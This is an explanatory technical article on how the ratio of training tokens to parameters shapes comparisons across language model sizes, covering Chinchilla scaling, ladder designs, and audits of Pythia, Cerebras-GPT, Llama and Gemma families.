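# Training Tokens per Parameter in Comparisons of Language Models of Different Sizes

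## Model size, training data and the ratio between them

Developers usually release language models in families of several sizes that share a design and a source of training text. To find out whether a behaviour grows or shrinks as models get larger, researchers run the same test on every member of a family and plot the score against size. The behaviour is often a safety concern, such as social bias or the leaking of private text. But the members of a family can also differ in how much text they were trained on, and developers follow different conventions for how that amount changes with size.

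Two model families from 2023 show how the ratio of training tokens to parameters affects a comparison between sizes. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Cerebras-GPT, from the chip company Cerebras Systems, runs from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and its training data grows with model size, from 2.2 billion tokens to 257 billion. Both families used the Pile, a public text collection. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) reports both families' scores on CrowS-Pairs, a test that pairs a stereotyping sentence with a less stereotyping one and measures how often the model assigns the stereotyping sentence the higher probability. Bias rises with size in both families, but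 the rise is almost four times as large in Cerebras-GPT. The average score goes from 61.8 at 1.4 billion parameters to 64.0 at 12 billion in Pythia, and from 57.6 at 1.3 billion to 65.7 at 13 billion in Cerebras-GPT.

Pythia's 2.2-point gain accompanies a roughly ninefold increase in parameters with the same data, while Cerebras-GPT's 8.1-point gain accompanies a tenfold increase in both parameters and data. At the top of the range, the two families have nearly the same model size and amount of data, and their scores are close. The gap is at the small end, where the Pythia model was trained on eleven times as much text as its Cerebras counterpart. Differences in tokenizer and a few details of architecture may explain some of that gap, and the scores are also noisy (Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model scores 65.6, higher than its 12-billion-parameter model). Even without those differences,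 two families could show different slopes if only one increased its training data with model size.

Which family is more biased depends on whether models are matched by size or by training computation. Among models of similar size with at least 1.3 billion but fewer than 12 billion parameters, Pythia scores higher. When Dey and colleagues instead paired models trained with about the same amount of computation, Cerebras-GPT scored 1 to 2 points higher in every pair.

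### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

The number of parameters, N, can usually be read off a model's name, but conventions differ on whether to count the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Embeddings barely affect the count in a large model, but they can be most of a small one. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, trained a 60-million-parameter model in which embeddings make up 55% of the total. If that model were trained on 1.2 billion tokens, it would have 20 tokens per parameter with embeddings counted and 44 without. N is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, because it can mean all the parameters or only those active for a given token.

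Training tokens, D, are the tokens that the model processes during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next token. The count includes repeats, so using 100 billion tokens of text four times gives a D of 400 billion. Dividing D by N, the number of parameters, gives tokens per parameter.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that pretraining takes. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a good approximation is

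C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about 2N operations per token, because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. The approximation goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a fuller count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within about 10%.

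Pretraining loss, L, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, measured on text held out from training. Lower is better. The smallest Cerebras-GPT model has a loss of 2.608 on the Pile and the largest has a loss of 1.572, which means that the typical probability given to the correct token rises from about 7% to about 21%.

### The Chinchilla formula and the figure of 20

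In the early 2020s developers put most of their extra compute into size. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended very large models trained on fairly modest amounts of data (a conclusion that Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, later traced to details of how the runs were counted and tuned), and many of the largest models trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested that practice by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarized the results in a formula:

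L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model and unlimited data, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. These two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, respectively. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

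DeepMind's own models illustrate the formula. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, followed the older approach. DeepMind tested the new advice with Chinchilla, which gave the formula its name and had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training data, for about the same compute. The last three rows below come from putting each model's N and D into the formula.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
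|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter (D/N) | about 1 | 20 |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data (B/D^β) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from the data term. Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.03 to its loss relative to Gopher's, but its additional training data reduces it by 0.09. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, with 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%.

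A model is compute-optimal when no other split of the same compute between N and D would give a lower loss. In the formula, this happens when 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would each lower the loss by the same amount, so αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale, and the constants A and B set its value. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives such a rule with both exponents fixed at one third.

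The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from two more direct estimates by Hoffmann and colleagues, not from the formula. For the first, they trained each size of model for several lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. For the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss. In both, the best N and the best D grew at almost the same rate. The first method put the optimum for a 1-billion-parameter model at 20.2 billion tokens and for a 10-billion-parameter model at 205 billion, and the second gave 20.0 and 219.5 billion.

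The printed constants of the fitted formula give more than the rule of thumb's 20 tokens per parameter, with 27 at 1 billion parameters and about 60 at 67 billion. Later work mostly supported the rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula, and the new fit implied 25.6 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found three defensible ways to count the parameters of the original models, differing by up to 15%, and got a ratio of about 20 from each.

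### How far the optimum moves

The rule of thumb comes from one laboratory's data, tokenizer and training recipe, a limit that *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) acknowledges when it applies the figure to a different setup. Other setups give different values. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an optimum of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two filtered web datasets, with no clear drift as compute grows. The tokenizer matters because the same text makes fewer tokens when each token covers more of it. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the optimal number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant across tokenizers, while the optimal number of tokens per parameter varies.

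Loss also changes little near the optimal ratio. In small runs on the Pile, Dey and colleagues found that loss was quite stable between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, with most differences no larger than the variation between repeated runs. A model family trained at 20 tokens per parameter and one trained at 30 may therefore both be close enough to optimal that a reviewer has little reason to argue over which is closer.

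A more serious limitation is that the formula adds a size term to a data term, which means that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skaling* on two grids of training runs. The additive formula was accurate in the middle of the grid but was off by up to several percent at the corners, where N and D are most out of balance. Most small models now fall in one of those corners because they are trained on a great deal of data. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, so that the value of more data depends on model size, cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

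### Why developers overtrain small models

Compute-optimal training minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given loss. Running the model takes further compute, roughly 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs a tenth as much per token as a 70-billion-parameter one. This saving lasts as long as the model is in use, and it can justify choosing the smaller model and training it far past the optimum. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, define over-training as using more tokens per parameter than is optimal for the compute used.

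An overtrained model has a lower loss than the same model stopped earlier, although the word "overtrained" suggests damage. With the same compute, its developer could have reached a still lower loss by training a larger model on less data. Loss also remains predictable in overtrained models. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model at 640 tokens per parameter from runs that used a three-hundredth of the compute.

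The benefit of overtraining depends on how a model is used. Dey and colleagues estimated that most Cerebras-GPT models were more compute-efficient overall than Pythia models until they had processed roughly 200 billion tokens in use. The case for overtraining is stronger when users sample many answers to a question and keep a correct one, because a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included the compute for this repeated sampling in their calculation, using 106 models of up to 901 million parameters. The optimum moved to much smaller models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

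Current models are typically trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Huang and colleagues collected the published figures for 257 base models (models before any fine-tuning). The median dense model below 1 billion parameters had about 6,800 tokens per parameter. The median was 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. These medians mix many developers, so they do not describe any one family. But they do mean that if someone picks an existing small model and an existing large one to compare, the two will probably differ in tokens per parameter by a factor of ten or more.

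### Three ladders on one chart

Researchers call a set of models of increasing size a scaling ladder, and each model in it a rung. Plotting the rungs with parameters (N) on the horizontal axis and training tokens (D) on the vertical axis shows what a ladder holds fixed. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten. Three simple designs appear as straight lines on this chart.

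On a log-log plot of training tokens (D) against parameters (N), a fixed-data ladder of models, such as Pythia, is a horizontal line because every model has the same D. A fixed-ratio ladder, such as Cerebras-GPT, rises at 45 degrees because D grows in proportion to N. Developers still build fixed-ratio ladders, and *Puro-2B* (2026) compares training methods on one with 20 tokens per parameter. A fixed-compute ladder falls at 45 degrees because 6ND is constant, so a model ten times larger gets a tenth of the data. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine such lines, one per compute budget, to locate the optimum, and Gopher and Chinchilla lie close to another.

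Suppose all three ladders start from a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. One rung up, at 10 billion parameters, they have already moved far apart:

| Ladder | Training tokens at 10 billion parameters | Tokens per parameter | Compute, relative to the first rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | 20 billion | 2 | 10 times |
| Fixed ratio | 200 billion | 20 | 100 times |
| Fixed compute | 2 billion | 0.2 | the same |

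The chart also explains the pattern in the bias scores. Pythia's horizontal line at 300 billion tokens meets Cerebras-GPT's rising line at 15 billion parameters, just beyond the largest model in either family. The two families have almost the same loss near that crossing, 1.582 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and 1.572 for the 13-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT model. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, where the lines are far apart, the losses are 1.793 for Pythia and 1.997 for Cerebras-GPT.

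## Finding out what a model family holds fixed

Developers rarely state which line on the chart their models follow, and many families follow none of the three. Readers can work this out from each model's parameter and token counts, though getting those counts right takes some care.

### The audit in five steps

1. Find N for every size, using the developer's parameter table and not the model's name. The model that Google calls Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters, according to *Gemma 2* (2024). Note the total, the count without embeddings and, for a mixture-of-experts model, the active count.
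2. Find D for every size. A single figure for a whole family may describe only the corpus or the largest model. If the developer gives compute but no token count, C/6N recovers D. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its model with 405 billion parameters, which works out at 15.6 trillion tokens, the same number that Meta states directly. Copy qualifiers such as "more than" and "up to", and write "undisclosed" where the developer has published nothing.
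3. Divide D by N.
4. Plot log D against log N, with the compute-optimal line for reference. One set of estimates from Hoffmann and colleagues runs from 7.7 billion tokens at 400 million parameters, through 1.7 trillion at 67 billion, to 13.4 trillion at 520 billion.
5. Name the ladder from the steepness of the line between neighbouring rungs, log(D₂/D₁) / log(N₂/N₁). A value near 0 means fixed data, near 1 a fixed ratio, and near −1 fixed compute. If the steepness changes from step to step, the ladder is mixed, and each step needs its own label.

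### Token counts by family

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives one token count for all Pythia sizes, while Dey and colleagues list a separate count for each Cerebras-GPT model. Meta gives an exact count for Llama 3.1 405B, but its model card, in a copy that NVIDIA hosts, lists only "15T+" for the two smaller models. The Llama 3.2 counts come from Meta's model card *LLaMA 3.2 1B*. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the counts for four Gemma 3 sizes, and Google's model card *gemma 3 270m* gives the count for the fifth, which has 270 million parameters.

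The parameter counts below include embeddings but leave out the separate image encoders in Gemma 3. Ratios above 100 have two significant figures.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 70 million | 300 billion | 4,300 |
| Pythia 160M | 160 million | 300 billion | 1,900 |
| Pythia 410M | 410 million | 300 billion | 730 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.0 billion | 300 billion | 300 |
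| Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 billion | 300 billion | 210 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 300 billion | 110 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 billion | 300 billion | 43 |
| Pythia 12B | 12 billion | 300 billion | 25 |
| Cerebras-GPT 111M | 111 million | 2.2 billion | 20 |
| Cerebras-GPT 256M | 256 million | 5.1 billion | 20 |
| Cerebras-GPT 590M | 590 million | 11.8 billion | 20 |
| Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | 1.3 billion | 26.3 billion | 20 |
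| Cerebras-GPT 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 53.0 billion | 20 |
| Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 133 billion | 20 |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 13 billion | 257 billion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | over 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | over 15 trillion | about 210 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | up to 9 trillion | up to 7,300 |
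| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | up to 9 trillion | up to 2,800 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 760 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 billion | 8 trillion | 870 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.2 billion | 13 trillion | 480 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | 6 trillion | 22,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9 billion | 4 trillion | 1,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.8 billion | 12 trillion | 1,000 |
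| Gemma 3 27B | 27.0 billion | 14 trillion | 520 |
| Gemma 4, all five sizes | 5 to 31 billion | undisclosed | undisclosed |

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives detailed parameter counts for Gemma 4, but not the token counts needed to place the models on the chart. Google's public summary of training data for the European market doesn't provide them either. It covers the whole family in one entry, and its form offers three bands for the amount of text, with the middle band running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

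Ladders that researchers build for their own experiments are usually easier to classify. DataDecide, a suite for comparing training datasets, uses 100 tokens per parameter, according to the review of published designs in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026). The small-model ladder behind OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200, so it appears on the chart as four parallel lines, each with a fixed ratio.

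*Model casting & Low-parameter gating* (Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven models from Meta with 30 million to 5.79 billion non-embedding parameters. It gives the training length of each as 8T, which readers could easily misread as 8 trillion tokens, its meaning in most reports. Here T stands for 20 tokens per parameter, so every model has the same ratio, about 160 tokens per parameter.

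### Two families on the chart

Llama 3.1 is nearly a fixed-data ladder. From the smallest model to the largest, N grows about fiftyfold while D grows by at most 4%, a steepness of about 0.01. Tokens per parameter therefore fall from nearly 1,900 at 8 billion parameters to under 40 at 405 billion.

The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, is close to compute-optimal by two estimates. Meta trained small models on budgets of up to 10²² operations and extrapolated to its full budget, which gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. The estimates by Hoffmann and colleagues suggest roughly 10 trillion tokens for a model of that size. The 8-billion-parameter model got more than ninety times the 160 billion tokens it would have needed at 20 tokens per parameter. Meta did this on purpose, to get better performance for a given running cost.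 A comparison of these two models is therefore between a heavily overtrained model and one that is barely overtrained, if at all.

Gemma 3 is harder to label because Google chose a separate token budget for each size.

| Step | Change in N | Change in D | Steepness | Closest ladder type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M to 1B | × 3.7 | ÷ 3 | −0.84 | fixed compute |
| 1B to 4B | × 3.9 | × 2 | 0.51 | halfway between fixed data and fixed ratio |
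| 4B to 12B | × 3.0 | × 3 | 0.99 | fixed ratio |
| 12B to 27B | × 2.3 | × 1.17 | 0.19 | fixed data |

The 270-million-parameter model was trained on three times as many tokens as the 1-billion-parameter model, so any change in behaviour between them appeared in the larger model after training on much less text. Between 4 and 12 billion parameters, the number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size. The step from 12 to 27 billion comes closest to a comparison of size alone, but it only slightly more than doubles the parameter count. A plot of all five models against parameter count, N, doesn't show these differences in training data.

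The contents of the training data can also change with size. In Gemma 3, the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models take images as well as text, but the 1-billion-parameter model has no image encoder. Google says it raised the token budgets to allow for the mix of images and text. The token totals don't show how many of the larger models' tokens were text.

### Why Pythia fixed the data and Cerebras-GPT fixed the ratio

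Biderman and colleagues built Pythia for research into how models learn, and they put consistency between sizes ahead of performance. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens to match GPT-3 and OPT, two earlier families. Every size also processes the same text in the same order, in batches of about 2 million tokens, so all the models have seen the same documents after the same number of training steps. If one size has learned something by a given step that another has not, the difference cannot come from the documents they have seen.

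This made it possible to study how the frequency of a fact in the training text affects a model's ability to use it. Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy began to correlate with the frequency of relevant terms about 45% of the way through training in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models. If each size had been trained on a different sample of text, they would have had to rule out that the larger models' text just contained the relevant terms more often. The 154 saved checkpoints per model allow the same kind of comparison partway through training.

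Dey and colleagues, by contrast, trained Cerebras-GPT to help other groups decide how to use their training compute. They thought earlier open families, including Pythia, were a poor guide because their developers had not tried to use compute efficiently. In their tests on the Pile, about 20 tokens per parameter gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, so they trained every model at that ratio. Each model's loss is therefore roughly the lowest achievable with the compute used to train it.

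A model family like this is good for forecasting. Dey and colleagues used the models up to 6.7 billion parameters to predict the loss of the 13-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. Average benchmark accuracy also followed a straight line on logarithmic axes as the Cerebras-GPT models grew, while the lines for Pythia and OPT bent. When every model in a family is trained on the same amount of data, the small models are far past the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters and the large ones are near it. The curve then reflects changes in both model size and tokens per parameter, so it is risky to extend it to a larger model meant to be trained at the compute-optimal ratio.

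Each choice suits what its group designed the family to do. Pythia is better for studying how a model of a given size learns from a given body of text, and Cerebras-GPT is better for predicting how well a model trained with a larger compute budget will perform.

Other training settings also vary with model size in both families. Pythia's peak learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, falls from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest. In Cerebras-GPT, the batch size grows about ninefold. Such differences can move individual models off the trend. When Dey and colleagues retrained the models with up to 2.7 billion parameters using a method that transfers a tuned learning rate from one size to the next, the typical scatter in loss around the trend fell from 0.66% to 0.04%.

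### Embeddings in small models

Developers tend to use one vocabulary for a whole model family, so embeddings make up a large share of the parameters in its smallest models. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* lists 170 million embedding parameters for that model and 100 million in its transformer layers.

| Model | Non-embedding parameters | Tokens per parameter, all counted | Tokens per parameter, without embeddings |
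|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 100 million | 22,000 | 60,000 |
| Pythia 70M | 19 million | 4,300 | 16,000 |
| Pythia 12B | 11.3 billion | 25 | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0 billion | 760 | 990 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.3 billion | 870 | 960 |

Including embeddings in the parameter count can reverse a trend. From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, tokens per parameter rise if the count includes embeddings but fall slightly if it excludes them.

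The choice of parameter count also stretches or shrinks the size axis. Pythia's largest model is 171 times the size of its smallest by total parameters, but 599 times by non-embedding parameters. For the same scores, the average change per tenfold increase in size is therefore about 20% smaller with the non-embedding count. Biderman and colleagues name their models by total parameters but recommend the non-embedding count for most analyses. A researcher has to use the same count at every size.

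The two smallest Gemma 4 models complicate this further, because they have extra embeddings for each layer. Google calls one of them E2B, for "effective 2.3 billion", although it has about 5 billion parameters in total.

### Total and active parameters

Gemma 4 also includes a mixture-of-experts model, 26B-A4B, with 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. Its training token count is undisclosed, but any count would give almost seven times as many tokens per active parameter as per total parameter.

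The size rank of 26B-A4B also depends on whether we count total or active parameters. It is the second-largest of the five models by total parameters, but by active parameters it falls between the two smallest, if those are measured by their effective sizes. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the five scores rise steadily with total size: 60.0, 69.4, 77.2, 82.6 and 85.2. In order of active or effective size, the scores are 60.0, 82.6, 69.4, 77.2 and 85.2, so they no longer rise steadily.

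The active parameter count is the right one for estimating compute with 6ND. It is less clear whether the active or total count matters for a behaviour such as memorizing text, so a cautious researcher would report both, or leave the mixture-of-experts model out of a trend of dense models.

### Repeated text and the last stage of training

Biderman and colleagues trained a second set of Pythia models on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. That left 207 billion tokens, so they went through the text about one and a half times to reach the usual 300 billion. The 12-billion-parameter model in this set has 25 tokens per parameter by the normal count, which includes repeats, but only 17 distinct tokens per parameter. The standard models don't complete one pass, because the full Pile is 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer.

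Repetition of training data matters less for a comparison when every size repeats the same amount, as in Pythia. On a fixed-ratio ladder, the largest models may have to repeat text when the smaller ones do not. With a corpus of 207 billion tokens and 20 tokens per parameter, this happens above about 10 billion parameters. An auditor should therefore record the size of the corpus next to D.

Tokenizers can also distort comparisons between families. Llama 3's tokenizer produces about a fifth fewer tokens than Llama 2's from the same English text. This problem doesn't arise within a family whose models share a tokenizer.

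Another difference can go unnoticed in the final stage of pretraining, when developers lower the learning rate towards zero and often switch to a mix with more high-quality text. Meta tested the effect by adding the training questions from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, to this stage. The same data improved the 8-billion-parameter model by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. Meta left such questions out of the final stage for the models it released.

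The final stage of training may use too few tokens for a difference in it to show up in the table of token counts. In related tests of data quality, Meta ran this stage for 40 billion tokens, which is less than 0.3% of a 15-trillion-token budget and would be lost when D is rounded. The auditor therefore has to look for a description of the final stage and check whether it was the same for every model size.

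### Small models made from larger ones

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the one token that actually came next. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger "teacher" model's probabilities for many possible next tokens. Each position in the text carries more information, so a distilled model learns more from the same D. Google used distillation for the smaller Gemma 2 models to imitate training on more text than it had.

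Distillation can have a large effect. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once with ordinary training and once with distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 with ordinary training and 67.7 with distillation. Google also compared the two methods at three smaller sizes by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A distilled model with 400 million parameters reached a perplexity of 17, the same as an ordinarily trained model two and a half times larger, with 1 billion parameters.

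This complicates size comparisons within Gemma 2, because Google distilled the 2B and 9B models but not the 27B. The average score on eight benchmarks rises by 20 points from 2B to 9B and by only 4 from 9B to 27B. The change of method may explain some of that flattening. But training data also grew more slowly over the second step, and high scores have less room to rise, so the published scores are not enough to determine how much the change of method contributed. Gemma 3 avoids the problem because Google distilled every size in the original release.

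Pruning, which removes parts of a trained model to make a smaller one, further complicates the comparison. Meta made the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters by pruning, then used distillation to recover lost performance, with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as teachers. Meta reports up to 9 trillion training tokens for these models, but that figure excludes the text used to train the larger model whose parameters each one started with. The compute formula also leaves out the work of producing the teachers' outputs, which Meta lists as 86,000 hours of processor time, in addition to 833,000 hours of training.

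The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion parameters. Adding these two models would extend the range to 1 to 405 billion, but they differ from the others in how Meta made them as well as in N and D. A researcher who needs the wider range can plot them with a separate marker and check whether the trend holds without them.

Llama 3.1 itself has a milder version of the problem. Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the two smaller ones during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Comparing the base models avoids this.

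## What the trend along each kind of ladder measures

The steepness of a ladder determines what a plot of behaviour against model size shows. To see how, suppose that a score y changes by a fixed number of points whenever N rises tenfold, and by some other fixed number whenever D rises tenfold:

y = constant + a log N + b log D

The logarithms are to base 10. The size slope, a, is the change in y for a tenfold rise in N at constant D. The data slope, b, is the change for a tenfold rise in D at constant N.

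On a ladder with steepness g, D grows in proportion to N^g, so log D = log k + g log N for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

y = (constant + b log k) + (a + gb) log N

The part in brackets is the same for every rung, so the scores lie on a straight line with slope a + gb. On a fixed-data ladder (g = 0), that slope is just the size slope, a. It is a + b on a fixed-ratio ladder (g = 1) and a − b on a fixed-compute ladder (g = −1).

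### One behaviour, four trends

If an unwanted behaviour has a = +4 and b = −6, larger models show more of it and longer training reduces it.

| Ladder | g | Change in score per tenfold rise in N |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | 0 | +4 |
| D grows as the square root of N | 0.5 | +1 |
| Fixed ratio | 1 | −2 |
| Fixed compute | −1 | +10 |

A team with a fixed-data family would report that the behaviour grows with size, a team with a fixed-ratio family would report that it shrinks, and both measurements would be correct. The trend disappears at g = 2/3, where D grows a little less than fivefold for each tenfold rise in N, so a flat line doesn't show that size has no effect.

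The trend on a mixed ladder changes from step to step. In Gemma 3, this behaviour would rise by 5.1 points from 270 million to 1 billion parameters and by 0.6 from 1 to 4 billion, then fall by 0.9 from 4 to 12 billion and rise by 1.0 from 12 to 27 billion. This pattern comes entirely from Google's token budgets, but a reader might mistake it for a sudden change in small models followed by a plateau.

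The same arithmetic gives a rough reading of the bias scores that Dey and colleagues reported. Pythia's scores rise by about 2.4 points per tenfold increase in N, and Cerebras-GPT's rise by 8.1. If both families shared the two slopes, a would be 2.4 and b would be 5.7. Comparing the two smallest of those models directly, at 1.3 and 1.4 billion parameters, gives a b of only about 4. The estimates disagree partly because Cerebras-GPT scores 1.7 points higher even at the top of the range, where the two families nearly match in N and D. More training text seems to go with more bias here, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

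### Batch size and quantization

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured critical batch size along two kinds of ladder. A batch is the text that a model processes before each update of its parameters. When batches are small, doubling their size roughly halves the number of training steps needed to reach a given loss. Beyond the critical batch size, doubling saves less. Zhang and colleagues set this threshold at the point where training takes 20% more steps than it would if each doubling exactly halved the number of steps.

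In models from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the critical batch size grew as N^0.47, where N is the parameter count. It roughly tripled for each tenfold rise in N. When the larger models were instead trained on only 3.07 billion tokens, the amount that suits the 151-million-parameter model, the exponent was 0.087, a rise of 22% per tenfold rise in N.

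The exponents in a power law like this one are slopes on logarithmic axes, so a = 0.087 and a + b = 0.47, which puts b at about 0.38. Zhang and colleagues also varied D alone on a 302-million-parameter model. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) quotes the resulting exponent as 0.47, somewhat higher than 0.38. Either figure implies that most of the growth comes from data, an interpretation that *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) repeats.

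With quantization, even the direction of the trend can depend on the ladder. Quantizing a model means storing its parameters with fewer bits, so it needs less memory to run, but its loss usually rises. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens, quantized them afterwards, and fitted the increase in loss as a power law in N and D. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a similar law for models that use 4-bit numbers during training. The last three columns below, calculated from the fitted exponents, give the factor by which the increase in loss changes when N rises tenfold.

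| | Size exponent | Data exponent | Fixed data | Fixed ratio | Fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized after training (Kumar and colleagues) | −0.344 | +0.507 | × 0.45 | × 1.46 | × 0.14 |
| Quantized during training (Chen and colleagues) | −0.219 | +0.075 | × 0.60 | × 0.72 | × 0.51 |

When a model is quantized after training, each tenfold increase in N cuts the damage by more than half on a fixed-data ladder but raises it by almost half on a fixed-ratio ladder. When quantization happens during training, the damage falls with model size on all three ladders. It still grows with D, which earlier scaling laws for this kind of training left out, but the exponent on D is too small to reverse the trend.

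The reversal is less certain than the fixed-data decline, because it depends on the difference between two fitted exponents. Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants depend heavily on architecture and dataset. Their data exponent has some support from *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024), which quantized checkpoints from partway through Pythia's training and found that damage grew as D^0.53. Comparing the finished Pythia models can't reveal this growth, because they all have the same D.

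The training schedule may account for part of that data slope. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that quantization damage in the model SmolLM3 increased as the learning rate fell. Later checkpoints usually have lower learning rates as well as more training tokens, so b can include the effects of both.

### A property that depends only on the ratio

Suppose a score falls by 5 points for each tenfold rise in tokens per parameter and depends on nothing else. Then a = +5 and b = −5. In a family like Pythia, where tokens per parameter fall from about 4,300 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest, the score rises by 11 points, which looks like a strong effect of size. The score stays flat on a fixed-ratio ladder and rises by 10 points per tenfold rise in N on a fixed-compute ladder.

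In this example, a 70-million-parameter model trained on 1.75 billion tokens would score the same as a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion, because both have 25 tokens per parameter.

Membership inference comes close to this pattern. This attack guesses whether a text was in a model's training data, here from the model's loss on that text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) predicts the attack's success from a model's storage capacity divided by the size of its dataset. The paper estimates capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so the prediction depends on the ratio of distinct training data to parameters.

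They tested the prediction on models with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters, training both at the same three levels of data per parameter. The scores below are F1 scores in percent, and random guessing would score 50.

| Data per parameter, relative to the lowest level | Predicted score | 124 million parameters | 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | 55 | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| 4.1 | 75 | 65.7 | 71.1 |
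| 1 | 95 | 98.0 | 95.9 |

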